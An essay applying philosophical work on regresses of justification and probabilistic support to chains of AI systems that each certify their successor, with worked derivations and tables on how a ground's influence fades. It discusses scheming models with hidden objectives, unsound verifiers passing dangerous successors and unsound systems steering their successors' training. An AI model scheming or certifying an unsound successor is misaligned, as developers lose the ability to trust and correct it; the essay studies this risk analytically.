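# How Justification Holds Up or Decays Along Long Chains of AI Verifiers

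## Chains of AI verifiers and the regress of reasons

A chain of AI verifiers is a series of AI systems in which each one helps to decide whether the next deserves trust. Suppose a laboratory's staff examine a system by every means they have, including reading its output, trying to provoke it into misbehaving, and studying its internal workings. They then use it to test a second, somewhat more capable system. The second helps to test a third, and so on, until the laboratory has a system whose work no person can check. If someone asks why this last system is safe, the answer is that the previous system approved it. The same question then arises about the previous system, and about each one before it, back to the people who examined the first. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and the justification of beliefs, have long argued about chains of this shape, and much of that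 argument also applies to AI verifiers.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan, mainly to criticise it. The paper numbers the AI systems Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1, that is, to make it pursue the aims its developers intend. They then estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the laboratory deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming and that the capability gap between successive agents stays small. At first, humans choose the research directions and judge what the experiments prove. Later, the agents do most of this too, and the humans' role becomes like that of a funding body that reads reports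 on its grants.

One reason a developer might come to depend on a chain of AI verifiers is that people may become unable to do the checking themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave this reason for a new research programme. It argued that people will not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so techniques that depend on human supervision will not work for those systems, and AI systems must help to evaluate other AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues add that the solution to aligning a very capable system may rest on arguments that people cannot follow, in which case extra time for human review would not help.

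Cost is another reason, and it applies well before anyone reaches that limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates tasks that people could check, but at a cost above the value of the work (such as auditing every line of an enormous AI-written code base), from tasks that people could not check at any cost, because the feedback comes too late or the task is too complex. In its model, the cost of AI checking falls towards zero as computing power grows, and firms rationally replace human checkers, although small alignment errors then build up, as in a photocopy of a photocopy. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* goes further and treats deference as increasingly uncompetitive for developers to avoid. Deference here means that AIs do virtually all of the work of developing more capable and aligned successors. These arguments about incentives give a developer grounds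 for relying on AI verifiers whether or not the verifiers are any good.

A verifier is any system, human or AI, that judges whether another system deserves trust. To certify a successor is to judge it trustworthy, so that people use it and may let it judge the next one. A generation is sound if it is trustworthy, which requires both good aims and the ability to judge a successor. A system with no hidden objective may still pass a dangerous successor because it misreads the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues account for this by saying that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to evaluate that research well enough to judge Agent N+2 reliably.

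Certification is a verifier's judgement, so a verifier may certify an unsound system or reject a sound one. A certificate also doesn't carry over automatically from one generation to the next. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, developers must recheck their guarantees whenever a revised system is going to select later ones. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. Near the start of a chain, people can still examine the work, but towards the end they must rely on the system that produced it, and therefore on whatever certified that system.

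### The regress problem and three answers

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) introduce the philosophical version of the problem with an example in *The Regress Problem*, the opening chapter of *Fading Foundations*. A man believes that there is a poisonous snake under his bed because his neighbour told him that one had escaped from the zoo. The neighbour learned this from a police text message, the head of police from the director of the zoo, and the director from the curator of the reptile house. Each of these reasons is good only if a further good reason supports it. The target of the chain is the claim whose justification is in question, here the claim about the bed. If the chain begins somewhere, the claim at which it begins is its ground.

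A chain of reasons must continue for ever, stop, or return to a reason already given. Scholars associate this trilemma with Agrippa, a Greek philosopher who probably lived in the first century AD and whose arguments survive in the writings of Sextus Empiricus. The ancient sceptics held that none of the three options justifies anything and that one should therefore suspend judgement, though they saw no harm in acting on a neighbour's word. Philosophers who want to show that beliefs can be justified have had to defend one of the three. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* explains that their theories differ in the shape of chain each accepts.

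Foundationalists think a chain of reasons can end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes this as the view that all knowledge and justified belief rest ultimately on noninferential knowledge or justified belief, which need not be inferred from anything else. Aristotle held a view of this kind, and Descartes hoped to have found his foundation in "I think, therefore I am". The difficulty is explaining why the chain may end at a particular belief. Any explanation adds another reason to the chain, but without one the stopping point seems arbitrary. For AI verifiers, the obvious foundation is that people checked the first system and it is sound, but a sceptic will ask what made their tests good enough.

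Coherentism is the circular answer to the regress, though its defenders don't simply endorse arguing in a circle. They hold that a whole system of beliefs is justified when the beliefs fit together, and that a single belief is justified by being part of that system. Bertrand Russell raised an objection in 1906 that still troubles them. Bishop Stubbs died in his bed, but someone could invent other claims that fit perfectly with the claim that he was hanged for murder. A group of AI systems that vouch for one another faces the same objection, since their verdicts might agree just as well if every one of them were unsound.

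Infinitism, the remaining response to the regress, accepts an endless series of reasons. Hardly anyone took it seriously until Peter Klein defended it around 2000. In *Infinitism*, Klein concedes that an endless process looks bad, because if there is always another reason to find, giving the first one seems to gain nothing. His case rests on two principles. No claim may appear among its own supporting reasons, which rules out circles, and every reason needs a further reason, which rules out arbitrary stops. Only an endless series that never repeats satisfies both. Critics reply that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many reasons. Klein answers that the reasons need only be available, and that a responsible person traces them as far as the situation requires.

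### Probability along a single link

All three answers rely on one claim being a reason for another but leave that relation undefined. Much of the older discussion tacitly treated it as entailment, where a true reason guarantees a true conclusion. Hardly any evidence about an AI system provides that guarantee. A clean test result, for example, makes it more probable that the system is sound but leaves room for error.

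Conditional probability gives this an exact form. The conditional probability of A given R, written P(A|R), is the probability of A on the supposition that R is true: the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of R. One also needs the probability of A on the supposition that R is false, written P(A|¬R). In their second chapter, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, say that R gives A probabilistic support when

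P(A|R) > P(A|¬R),

that is, when A is more probable if R is true than if R is false.

Let R be "the first system is sound" and A "the second system is sound". Suppose, with figures invented for the arithmetic, that P(A|R) is 0.95 and P(A|¬R) is 0.20. The usual symbols for these two numbers are α (alpha) and β (beta). Beta need not be zero, because an unsound verifier may happen to pass a successor that is sound anyway, for instance because the people who trained it did their own part well. Since 0.95 is greater than 0.20, the soundness of the first system supports the soundness of the second. To find out how probable the second claim is outright, one needs the probability of R as well, say 0.90, and the law of total probability:

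P(A) = P(A|R) × P(R) + P(A|¬R) × P(¬R).

Among a thousand laboratories in this situation, 900 would have a sound first system, and 855 of those (95 per cent) would also have a sound second system. Of the 100 with an unsound first system, 20 would still have a sound second system. In total, 875 of the thousand would have a sound second system, so P(A) is 0.875.

People tend to forget the 0.20, the probability of A when R is false. The epistemologist William Alston thought that standard probability theory left out how probable the reason itself is, and on Atkinson and Peijnenburg's reading, his remedy amounts to multiplying P(A|R) by P(R). In the example this gives 0.855, which is only slightly too low for one link. Over a long chain, the same omission repeats at every link, and the total error is no longer small. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2019) point out in *Finite Minds and Open Minds* that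 the full formula also keeps P(A) between the two conditional probabilities, here 0.20 and 0.95, even if we have no idea how probable R is.

Support in this sense is a weak condition. It holds if α is 0.02 and β is 0.01, yet A is then very improbable however probable R is. René van Woudenberg and Ronald Meester raised this as an objection, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that they consider probabilistic support necessary for justification but not sufficient. They also leave open the kind of probability, which may be a person's degree of belief or the frequency of an event, since the same law governs both.

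### Probability, justification and understanding

A figure such as 0.875 gives the probability that the last system is sound. Whether anyone is justified in believing that the system is sound, and whether anyone understands why it is, are separate questions.

A case that Martin Smith borrowed from Dana Nelkin, and that Atkinson and Peijnenburg discuss, distinguishes the first two. A computer picks its background colour at random, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and otherwise blue. The owner switches it on, goes into the next room and believes, because of the odds, that the screen is blue. Bruce, who knows nothing of the odds, walks in and sees a blue screen. Bruce could be hallucinating, or a coloured lamp could be shining on the screen, so the owner's evidence may well make "blue" more probable than Bruce's does. Smith nevertheless holds that Bruce is justified and the owner is not.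 His verdict can be disputed, but the contrast applies to verifiers. A verifier that trusts a successor because nearly all successors of its type have turned out sound has evidence like the owner's, and it would need to examine that particular successor to get evidence like Bruce's.

In *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, Podlaskowski and Joshua Smith (2014) imagine Carl, who can calculate any conditional probability along a chain of reasons, however long, but cannot grasp some of the concepts those reasons involve. They conclude that his calculations do not justify his beliefs. A developer might well end up in Carl's position, with a respectable success rate for every link and a safety argument that nobody on the staff can understand. But justification may not always require this kind of understanding. Someone who takes a medicine because a competent doctor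 prescribed it seems justified in expecting it to work, even without knowing how it works. However, other people can examine the doctor's training and record, while the examiners in a chain of AI verifiers may themselves be AI systems.

### Two directions

The philosophers' chain runs from the target back through its reasons, and nothing in its construction requires it to end. People have long found this absurd, as in the story of the old lady who tells a lecturer that the world rests on a tortoise, with "turtles all the way down" below it. *Epistemic Foundationalism and Aristotle's Principle of the Absolute* (2010) uses the story to introduce a point from the Dutch logician Evert Willem Beth: whether a series must have a first member depends on what its members are and how they are related. The positive whole numbers have a smallest member, for example, but there is none once the negative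 whole numbers are included. Chains of reasons therefore have to be examined separately, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg have proved that when the links are probabilistic, an endless chain can still give its target a definite probability.

A chain of AI generations is finite, because it starts with a first system, which people checked, and on any given day it has a latest one. Foundationalists favor this structure. A finite chain does not end the regress of reasons, though, because anyone who asks why the latest system is sound must trace the chain back to the first system, and can then ask what justified its human examiners' confidence.

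The 2010 paper has an example in which causes and reasons run in opposite directions. A colony of bacteria grows from a single mutant founder. A mutant mother has a mutant daughter with probability 0.99, and a normal mother has one with probability 0.02. The colony's history runs from the founder to the present, while the reasons for thinking that a bacterium in today's sample is a mutant run back to its mother, its grandmother and eventually the founder. The same two probabilities describe both chains. Peijnenburg and Atkinson remark that their formulas apply to causal chains as well as to chains of belief, provided that causation is understood probabilistically. Both readings apply to AI verifiers, because Agent N's soundness is evidence that Agent N+1 is sound and also part of the cause, since Agent N helped align it.

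Some arrangements of AI verifiers do not run forward from one generation to the next. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers what it calls a supervisory tower, in which one system checks the AI that people want to control, a second checks the first checker, a third checks the second, and so on. The paper treats each supervisor as a system that can modify itself, so a verdict reached today may not hold after the supervisor's next change. It denies that a series of certificates, one per stage, ever amounts to a single certificate that the safe behaviour will persist. The tower starts from the system in question and goes up through its supervisors, just as the philosophers' chain goes from a target to its reasons, and it has no top unless someone decides where to stop. In a chain of generations, by contrast, the early human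 checks have already taken place, and it is uncertain how much justification they still provide after many links.

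## The argument that support fades to nothing along a chain

The best-known argument that a long chain of fallible judgements ends up supporting nothing comes from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in the section *Of scepticism with regard to reason*. Hume starts from arithmetic. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. Someone who has added up a long column of figures should therefore correct their confidence in the total with a second judgement, about how often their calculations have been right. The total is then only probable. Hume remarks that merchants already accept this, since they rely on the structure of their account books as well as on the accountant's skill.

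The judgement about one's own reliability also comes from a fallible mind, so one must check how well one judges reliability, and then check that answer too. Hume counts as far as a "fourth doubt" and holds that the series has no end. On his account, even a favourable verdict weakens the original belief a little further, because the verdict is itself only probable. No finite quantity can survive a decrease that goes on for ever, he reasons, so the belief weakens until "there remain nothing of the original probability".

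Hume could find no error in the argument, but he saw that people who follow it keep their beliefs. He wrote that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and that after a check or two the reasoning becomes too strained to affect what we believe. He took this as evidence that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reasoning. That may explain why people keep their beliefs, but it does not justify those beliefs. Likewise, habit would not justify a developer's trust in the tenth AI system in a chain.

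### The multiplication

Hume gave no figures, but many later readers have illustrated his argument by multiplying probabilities. Suppose each judgement in a chain has a probability of 0.9 of being right. The probability that all of them are right is then 0.81 for two judgements, 0.59 for five, 0.35 for ten and about 0.005 for fifty. More reliable judgements only slow the decline. At 0.99 each, the probability that a hundred are all right is 0.37.

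Even if multiplying is correct, the argument needs another assumption, because a quantity can keep shrinking without approaching zero. The product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, with each factor closer to 1 than the last, never falls below one half. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised an objection of this kind against Hume in 1785. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, accepts the usual reply that Hume need only suppose that the chance of error never drops below some fixed minimum, however small. That seems true of human judgement, and it is hard to see why AI systems would be different. If the argument fails, then, the mistake must be in multiplying.

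### Lewis and Reichenbach

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis used the same multiplication to reach a different conclusion. In *Mind and the World Order* (1929) he agreed that all our knowledge of nature is only probable. But he thought that a claim is probable only given some other claim, which may itself be probable only given another. He multiplied the probabilities along the chain to get the target's probability. If the chain never reached a certainty, every factor would be below one and the product would come to zero. Lewis thought this absurd and inferred that the chain must end in something certain, writing in 1946 that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain."

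Hume's doubts are about a thinker's own earlier judgements, while Lewis's chain connects different claims about the world. In their book, Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove that the two chains are formally equivalent, so a mathematical mistake about one is also a mistake about the other.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach wrote to Lewis in 1930, soon after reading the book, and they argued for more than twenty years. Reichenbach pictured knowledge as an elastic net of probability relations "floating in open space". He thought the demand for a certainty underneath it was "a remnant of rationalism", from a time when philosophers equated knowledge with certainty. He also objected that Lewis's multiplication left out a term. Bertrand Russell had independently made the same mistake in *Human Knowledge* (1948). Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter of March 1949, and Russell admitted it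 within a month.

Lewis and Reichenbach debated the matter at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 1951. In the published version, Lewis doubted that the correction would save Reichenbach's point and challenged him to prove that an endless regress of probabilities could settle on any value other than zero. The demand was fair, because the omitted term might have made no difference in the long run. Reichenbach died in April 1953 without answering it, and *Grounds and limits* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2011) later gave an example of a regress that settles on a nonzero value.

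### "Every link holds" and "the conclusion is true"

Lewis, like Alston, left out the probability that a conclusion is true when the reason for it is false. Multiplying 0.9 by itself ten times gives the probability that every link in the chain holds, if each link depends only on the one before it. The conclusion is at least this probable, and usually more so, because it can be true even if a link fails.

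Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, illustrate the point with Maurice, a mathematician who adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Maurice may have made two mistakes that cancelled each other out, in which case his answer is right although his calculation is wrong. They then work through a chain of doubts about his answer. Each claim in the chain has a probability of 0.9 if the claim behind it is true and 0.5 if that claim is false, and Maurice treats the claim at the far end as certain. With the same figures, multiplication gives very different results:

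| Number of links | Probability that every link holds | Probability that the conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.833 |

Among a thousand chains of ten links, about 349 would contain no failure. About 484 more would contain at least one failure and still end in a true conclusion, but multiplying the links' probabilities leaves these out.

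Atkinson and Peijnenburg conclude that Hume's argument is invalid as it stands, and that once it is repaired, the influence of remote doubts fades rather than the probability of the belief. In the right-hand column, the second doubt lowers the probability by 0.04 and the third by 0.016, while the sixth to the tenth together lower it by less than 0.002. Each doubt changes the probability less than the one before, and some chains of doubts raise it. If the two conditional probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, and Maurice gives the claim at the far end a probability of 0.5, the probability of his answer rises with each doubt, from 0.55 to 0.575 to 0.588, and approaches 0.6. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suspect that Hume, who lacked modern probability theory, confused the shrinking influence of remote doubts with a shrinking probability of the belief.

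Scholars disagree about what Hume meant by "nothing". On the modern scale, a probability of zero means that a claim is certainly false. David Owen, a Hume scholar, objected that multiplication would therefore turn Hume from a sceptic into a dogmatist, someone certain that his beliefs are false. Millican answers that Hume measured evidence by subtracting the number of unfavourable cases from the number of favourable ones and dividing by the total. Zero on that scale means indifference, which is 0.5 on the modern one.

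On this reading, some chains do end as Hume predicted, even with the missing term restored. Suppose people whisper a yes-or-no message along a line, and each person reverses it with probability 0.1. A second reversal restores the original, so the message can be right despite mistakes. After ten people it is right with probability 0.55, although the probability that nobody made a mistake is only 0.35. After many more people, it is barely more reliable than a coin toss. This chain differs from Maurice's because a person who hears the wrong message has only a 0.1 chance of passing on the right one, whereas a failed step in Maurice's chain still leaves an even chance that the next claim is true.

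### Whether reason requires endless checking

Reid also objected to Hume that a favourable check ought to strengthen a belief, and D. G. C. MacNabb revived this objection in 1951. If someone who thought their calculations were 95 per cent reliable rechecks the record and finds that the figure is 97 per cent, they have no reason to become less confident in their answer. Hume himself observed that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident still when his friends approve it.

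Adding another judgement can raise or lower the probability, depending on where it is added. A new witness to an event makes the event more probable even if the witness is only slightly more likely to tell the truth than not, as long as the witnesses are independent. Someone who passes on another person's report adds a step at which the report can go wrong. AI verifiers that separately examine the same system are like the witnesses if their mistakes are independent. A verifier that certifies a successor, which then certifies another, adds a step to the chain.

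Millican's main objection is that reason does not oblige anyone to begin Hume's regress. Ted Morris, defending Hume in 1989, had argued that it is dogmatic to assess one's reliability once and then stop, unless one can show that this assessment is infallible. Millican tests Morris's argument on a case where he has to solve a quadratic equation and a wrong answer will cost him $1,000. If he has got 95 per cent of such equations right in the past, insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to him, so he has a good reason to look up his record.

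He has much less reason to assess how well he estimates his own record. If, say, independent feedback had repeatedly shown his estimates to be three points too high, he should lower 95 per cent to 92 and pay up to $80 for the insurance, but he would still give the same answer to the equation. He has no data for any estimate beyond this, so it would be guesswork. If he is worried about the equation, he would do better to solve it again by another method. People are also worse at judging their own judgement in the abstract than at solving the problems they have trained on, so further reflection may make them less accurate. Hume started from the sensible rule that we should trust a way of reasoning according to its record, and Millican thinks endless self-doubt fails this test. Millican also suggests Hume came to see the problem, since the argument does not reappear in the *Enquiry concerning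 Human Understanding* of 1748.

This is a good reply to Hume, but it is less reassuring about AI verifiers. A thinker can decline to raise another doubt, and the doubt then does no harm. In a chain of AI generations, each certification actually happens, and a mistaken one has consequences whether or not anyone reflects on it. Millican's insistence on evidence still applies. A developer can measure how often a verifier is right only by comparing its verdicts with an independent source of correct answers. Where people can no longer provide one, a figure for the verifier's reliability may be as much a guess as Millican's estimate of how well he estimates.

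### When a failure is final

Multiplication gives the right answer when a false reason guarantees a false conclusion at every link. β is then always zero, so the term that multiplication leaves out is also zero, and the conclusion is true only if every link holds. One of Millican's examples is an accumulator bet, in which a gambler bets on several matches and wins only if every prediction comes true.

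The bacterial colony described earlier, with an α of 0.99 and a β of 0.02, shows how much a small β can matter. After a hundred generations, a descendant of the mutant founder is a mutant with probability 0.68. If normal mothers could never have mutant daughters, a line that lost the mutation could not regain it, and the probability would be 0.37.

Dennis Dieks has suggested that Lewis was thinking only of cases where the missing term can be ignored. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Lewis never said so, although he had plenty of opportunity, and that a claim may have support apart from the particular reason given for it. In their earlier paper *Probability without certainty: Foundationalism and the Lewis-Reichenbach debate* (2005), they accept that Lewis's reasoning seems to suit some empirical situations but treat Reichenbach's position as the general one. They point out that if a conclusion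 has some chance of being true whether or not its ground is true, its probability must be above zero.

A probability above zero may still be very low. With an α of 0.9 and a β of 0.01, a chain of ten links that starts from a certainty gives its conclusion a probability of 0.37, barely above the 0.35 that multiplication gives. As the chain gets longer, the probability falls towards 0.09. Lewis's claim that it falls to zero would be wrong in theory for such a chain, but nearly right for anyone who had to rely on the conclusion.

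A false claim guarantees a false target only if β is zero at every link between them. For example, even if a false third claim guarantees a false fourth one, the chain can recover if the fifth can be true when the fourth is false. In a chain of AI verifiers, β would be zero at every link if no sound system could ever follow an unsound one, perhaps because each unsound system controlled the training of its successor.

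## The proof that an endless chain can still give a definite probability

Lewis had challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless regress of probabilities could settle on any value other than zero. Half a century later, Peijnenburg (2007) produced such a regress in *Infinitism Regained* and argued that there are many more. She and Atkinson published simpler examples over the next two years. The short proof behind them uses only the law of total probability and the formula for summing a geometric series. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification*, a critical reply, repeats the calculation in full and finds no fault with it. It objects that nothing in the examples shows that the justification comes from the endless series of reasons, since the same answer follows by ordinary deduction from the conditional probabilities.

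### The derivation

Call the target E₀. Its reason is E₁, the reason for E₁ is E₂, and so on without end. To keep things simple, let every link have the same two conditional probabilities: α, the probability of a claim if its reason is true, and β, its probability if its reason is false. The law of total probability then gives

P(E₀) = αP(E₁) + β(1 − P(E₁)),

or, after collecting the terms that contain P(E₁),

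P(E₀) = β + (α − β)P(E₁).

If E₁ is certainly false, the target has probability β. If E₁ is certainly true, the target gains a further α − β. The trouble is that nobody has supplied P(E₁). But E₁ has a reason of its own, so the same equation holds one step further back: P(E₁) = β + (α − β)P(E₂). Putting this in place of P(E₁) gives

P(E₀) = β + β(α − β) + (α − β)²P(E₂).

Now P(E₂) is the unknown, so one replaces it in the same way, then P(E₃), and so on. After n links the result is

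P(E₀) = β + β(α − β) + β(α − β)² + … + β(α − β)ⁿ⁻¹ + (α − β)ⁿP(Eₙ).

Every term except the last contains only α and β. The last term, the remainder, contains the probability of a claim n steps away, about which we may know nothing. But P(Eₙ) cannot be greater than one, so the remainder cannot be greater than (α − β)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows because α − β is a fraction below one. If α − β is 0.5, for instance, the remainder is below 0.001 after ten links, however probable the tenth claim is. The process can therefore give a definite probability without reaching a certainty, which Lewis thought was necessary.

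In an endless chain, then, only the series remains. Each term is α − β times the one before it, so multiplying the whole series by α − β reproduces every term except the first. The series minus (α − β) times itself is therefore just β, and dividing by 1 − (α − β) gives

P(E₀) = β/(1 − α + β).

This is the long-run value of the chain. It is above zero whenever β is, and nothing in it refers to a first claim.

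The law of total probability holds between any two neighbouring claims, however the rest of the chain bears on them. Unlike multiplication, the series therefore does not need each link to depend only on the one before, provided that α and β are right for each pair of neighbours. The formula holds even when α is smaller than β, so that each claim counts against the next, because the powers of a negative fraction also shrink towards zero. If α equals β, P(E₁) drops out at the first step and P(E₀) is β. *Probability functions, belief functions and infinite regresses* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2020) does not count that case as a regress, because the reasons make no difference.

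### A colony with no first mother

Atkinson and Peijnenburg's bacteria, which served earlier as a colony descended from one mutant founder, first appeared in 2009 in a version with no founder. Each bacterium has a single mother, and the line of mothers goes back for ever. E₀ is the claim that a particular bacterium alive today is mutated, and Eₙ is the claim that its ancestor n generations back was. With the same α of 0.99 and β of 0.02 as before, the formula gives

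P(E₀) = 0.02/(1 − 0.99 + 0.02) = 0.02/0.03 = 2/3.

The series begins 0.02 + 0.0194 + 0.0188, and each term is 3 per cent smaller than the one before. Ten terms add up to 0.175, a hundred to 0.635 and two hundred to 0.665. We can get as close to 2/3 as we like by adding more terms, and we never have to assign a probability to the claim where we stop.

A population of bacteria helps explain why the probability is two thirds. Suppose 2,000 of 3,000 bacteria are mutated and each of the 3,000 has one daughter. One per cent of the 2,000 mutated mothers have unmutated daughters, so 20 lines lose the mutation. Two per cent of the 1,000 unmutated mothers have mutated daughters, so 20 lines gain it, and the proportion stays at two thirds. If all 3,000 were mutated, 30 lines would lose the mutation and none would gain it, so the proportion would begin to fall. If none were mutated, it would begin to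 rise. Losses and gains balance only at two thirds.

The long-run value therefore depends only on the ratio between the rate of gain, β, and the rate of loss, 1 − α. If α were 0.90 instead of 0.99 and β were 0.20 instead of 0.02, both rates would be ten times higher and the target's probability would still be 2/3. Each link would give much weaker support, since the difference between α and β would be 0.70 instead of 0.97, and the colony would settle down faster.

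### Links of differing strength

Real reasons are not all equally good, so the general result has to allow each link its own α and β. Write α₀ and β₀ for the link between E₀ and E₁, α₁ and β₁ for the link between E₁ and E₂, and γ (gamma) for the difference α − β at each link. Two neighbouring links can then be treated as one. Substituting P(E₁) = β₁ + γ₁P(E₂) into P(E₀) = β₀ + γ₀P(E₁) gives

P(E₀) = β₀ + γ₀β₁ + γ₀γ₁P(E₂).

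This has the same form as the equation for a single link joining E₀ directly to E₂, with a β of β₀ + γ₀β₁ and a difference of γ₀γ₁.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg use this device for a regress whose links alternate between two strengths. Suppose, with invented figures, that the link nearest the target has an α of 0.95 and a β of 0.20, the next has 0.80 and 0.30, and the links keep alternating in this way. Each pair acts as one link with an α of 0.80 and a β of 0.425. Since all the pairs are alike, the simple formula applies, and the target has a probability of 0.425/0.625, or 0.68. An endless chain of only the stronger links would give 0.80, and one of only the weaker links would give 0.60.

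With no pattern at all among the links, one has to go on substituting. Podlaskowski and Smith, who are critics of the approach, print the general formula in a footnote. For a chain of n links it comes to

P(E₀) = β₀ + γ₀β₁ + γ₀γ₁β₂ + … + (γ₀γ₁ … γₙ₋₂)βₙ₋₁ + (γ₀γ₁ … γₙ₋₁)P(Eₙ).

The final term is again the remainder, and it now contains the product of all n differences. If that product shrinks to zero as the chain grows, the rest of the formula gives the target's probability.

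Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008), in *Probabilistic Justification and the Regress Problem*, give a case in which the links improve steadily further back in the chain. The link nearest the target has an α of 2/3 and a β of 1/3, the next has 3/4 and 1/4, the one after that 4/5 and 1/5, and so on. The differences are 1/3, 1/2, 3/5, 2/3, rising towards one. The series is 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/30 + 1/60 + ..., which sums to exactly 1/2. The product of the differences still tends to zero, because most of the numerators and denominators cancel, leaving 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)) after n links, or 1/66 after ten.

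### How the influence of the ground fades

The formulas are as useful for a finite chain, which has a ground, as for an endless one. If Eₙ is the ground, the product of the differences is its weight, so raising the ground's probability by 0.1 raises the target's probability by 0.1 times that product. Each additional link multiplies the weight by another number below one.

In the bacterial colony, the difference is 0.97, so the founder's weight shrinks by 3 per cent each generation and halves in about 23 generations. The table compares two colonies with the same α and β, one descended from an unmutated founder and the other from a mutated one.

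| Generations since the founder | Weight of the founder | Probability of a mutant today, founder unmutated | Probability of a mutant today, founder mutated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.020 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.175 | 0.912 |
| 23 | 0.496 | 0.336 | 0.832 |
| 50 | 0.218 | 0.521 | 0.739 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.635 | 0.683 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.665 | 0.667 |

Whether the founder was mutated greatly affects the target's probability after one generation, but hardly affects it after two hundred. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this fading foundations. The target's probability itself does not fade, and in the colony with the unmutated founder it rises. The links also stay equally strong, since every mother has the same effect on her own daughter.

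The speed of fading depends on the difference between α and β. In the example of Maurice's sum, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, so the difference is 0.4 and the ground keeps only about 1 per cent of its original weight after five links. With an α of 0.999 and a β of 0.001, the weight would take about 346 links to halve. A chain in which each claim depends heavily on its reason therefore preserves information about its ground for a long time, including the information that the ground was bad.

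When the links differ, their influence also fades with distance from the target. In the general formula, β₁ is multiplied by γ₀, and β₂ by both γ₀ and γ₁. Other things being equal, an error about the link next to the target therefore changes the target's probability more than the same error about a distant link.

### When the ground keeps its weight

The fading of the ground is not a theorem about all chains. It requires the product of the differences to vanish, and a product of numbers below one need not do so. The product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which showed that Hume needed a further assumption, never falls below one half. It is easy to build a chain with these differences. Let the link nearest the target have an α of 7/8 and a β of 1/8, the next 17/18 and 1/18, the next 31/32 and 1/32, and so on. The general formula then gives, for a very long chain,

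P(E₀) = 1/4 + 1/2 × P(ground).

The target has a probability of 3/4 if the ground is certainly true and 1/4 if it is certainly false. Adding more links hardly changes this. If the chain has no ground, its conditional probabilities allow the target's probability to be anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4.

As in the 2008 example, the links in this chain improve as one goes back, with α approaching one and β approaching zero, but here they improve faster. The speed matters because it determines the sum of the shortfalls, the amounts by which each difference α − β falls short of one. The product of the differences stays above zero if that sum is finite and is zero if it is infinite. In the 2008 example the shortfalls are 2/3, 2/4, 2/5, 2/6 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, though slowly. Here they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on, and their sum never reaches 0.65.

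In *The Solvability of Probabilistic Regresses*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2010) proved that the series built from the conditional probabilities always converges, and that its sum is the target's probability if the infinite product is zero. In the chain above, the series adds up to 1/4, which leaves out whatever the far end of the chain contributes.

An exception requires the difference between α and β to approach one along the chain, quickly enough that the shortfalls have a finite sum. If the difference never exceeds some fixed limit below one, even 0.9999, then each shortfall is at least 0.0001, their sum is infinite, and the ground fades. Hume assumed that the chance of error never drops below some minimum. The same assumption about each link guarantees that remote claims cease to matter.

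A chain that closes into a loop has no such exceptions. If n links lead from the target back to itself, the remainder contains P(E₀), which then equals the series divided by one minus the product of the differences. For the troublesome chain above, a loop gives 1/4 divided by 1/2, so the target has a probability of exactly 1/2, which the straight chain left undecided. If all the links are alike, a loop of any size gives β/(1 − α + β), the same as the endless line. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2010), in *Justification by Infinite Loops*, showed that the target's value is always well-defined as a loop grows without limit, and took this to suggest that infinitism fits better with a coherentist view of justification than with a linear one. The algebra favours loops, but it doesn't answer the objection about Bishop Stubbs, whose invented murder may belong to a loop with excellent conditional probabilities.

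### Entailment, and links that cannot recover

If every claim in a chain is true if and only if its reason is, then α is 1 and β is 0 at every link. The difference α − β is therefore 1 at every link, and the product of these differences is 1 however long the chain is. The target then has the same probability as the ground. If there is no ground, the equations reduce to P(E₀) = P(E₁) = P(E₂) and so on, which any probability satisfies, and the formula for the long-run value becomes 0/0. Exceptional chains are those whose links approach exact equivalence fast enough.

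Entailment is usually a one-way relation. If E₁ entails E₀, then α is 1, but E₀ may also be true when E₁ is false, so β can be above zero. Even then, the ground's weight cannot fade to zero unless the target is certain. When E₁ guarantees E₀, E₀ can be false only if E₁ is false, so the probability that E₀ is false is (1 − β₀) times the probability that E₁ is false. Repeating this step along the chain shows that the probability that the target is false equals the product of all the differences α − β times the probability that the ground is false. That last probability is at most one, so the product is at least the probability that the target is false. If the target has a 30 per cent chance of being false, the ground keeps a weight of at least 0.3 even across a million entailments.

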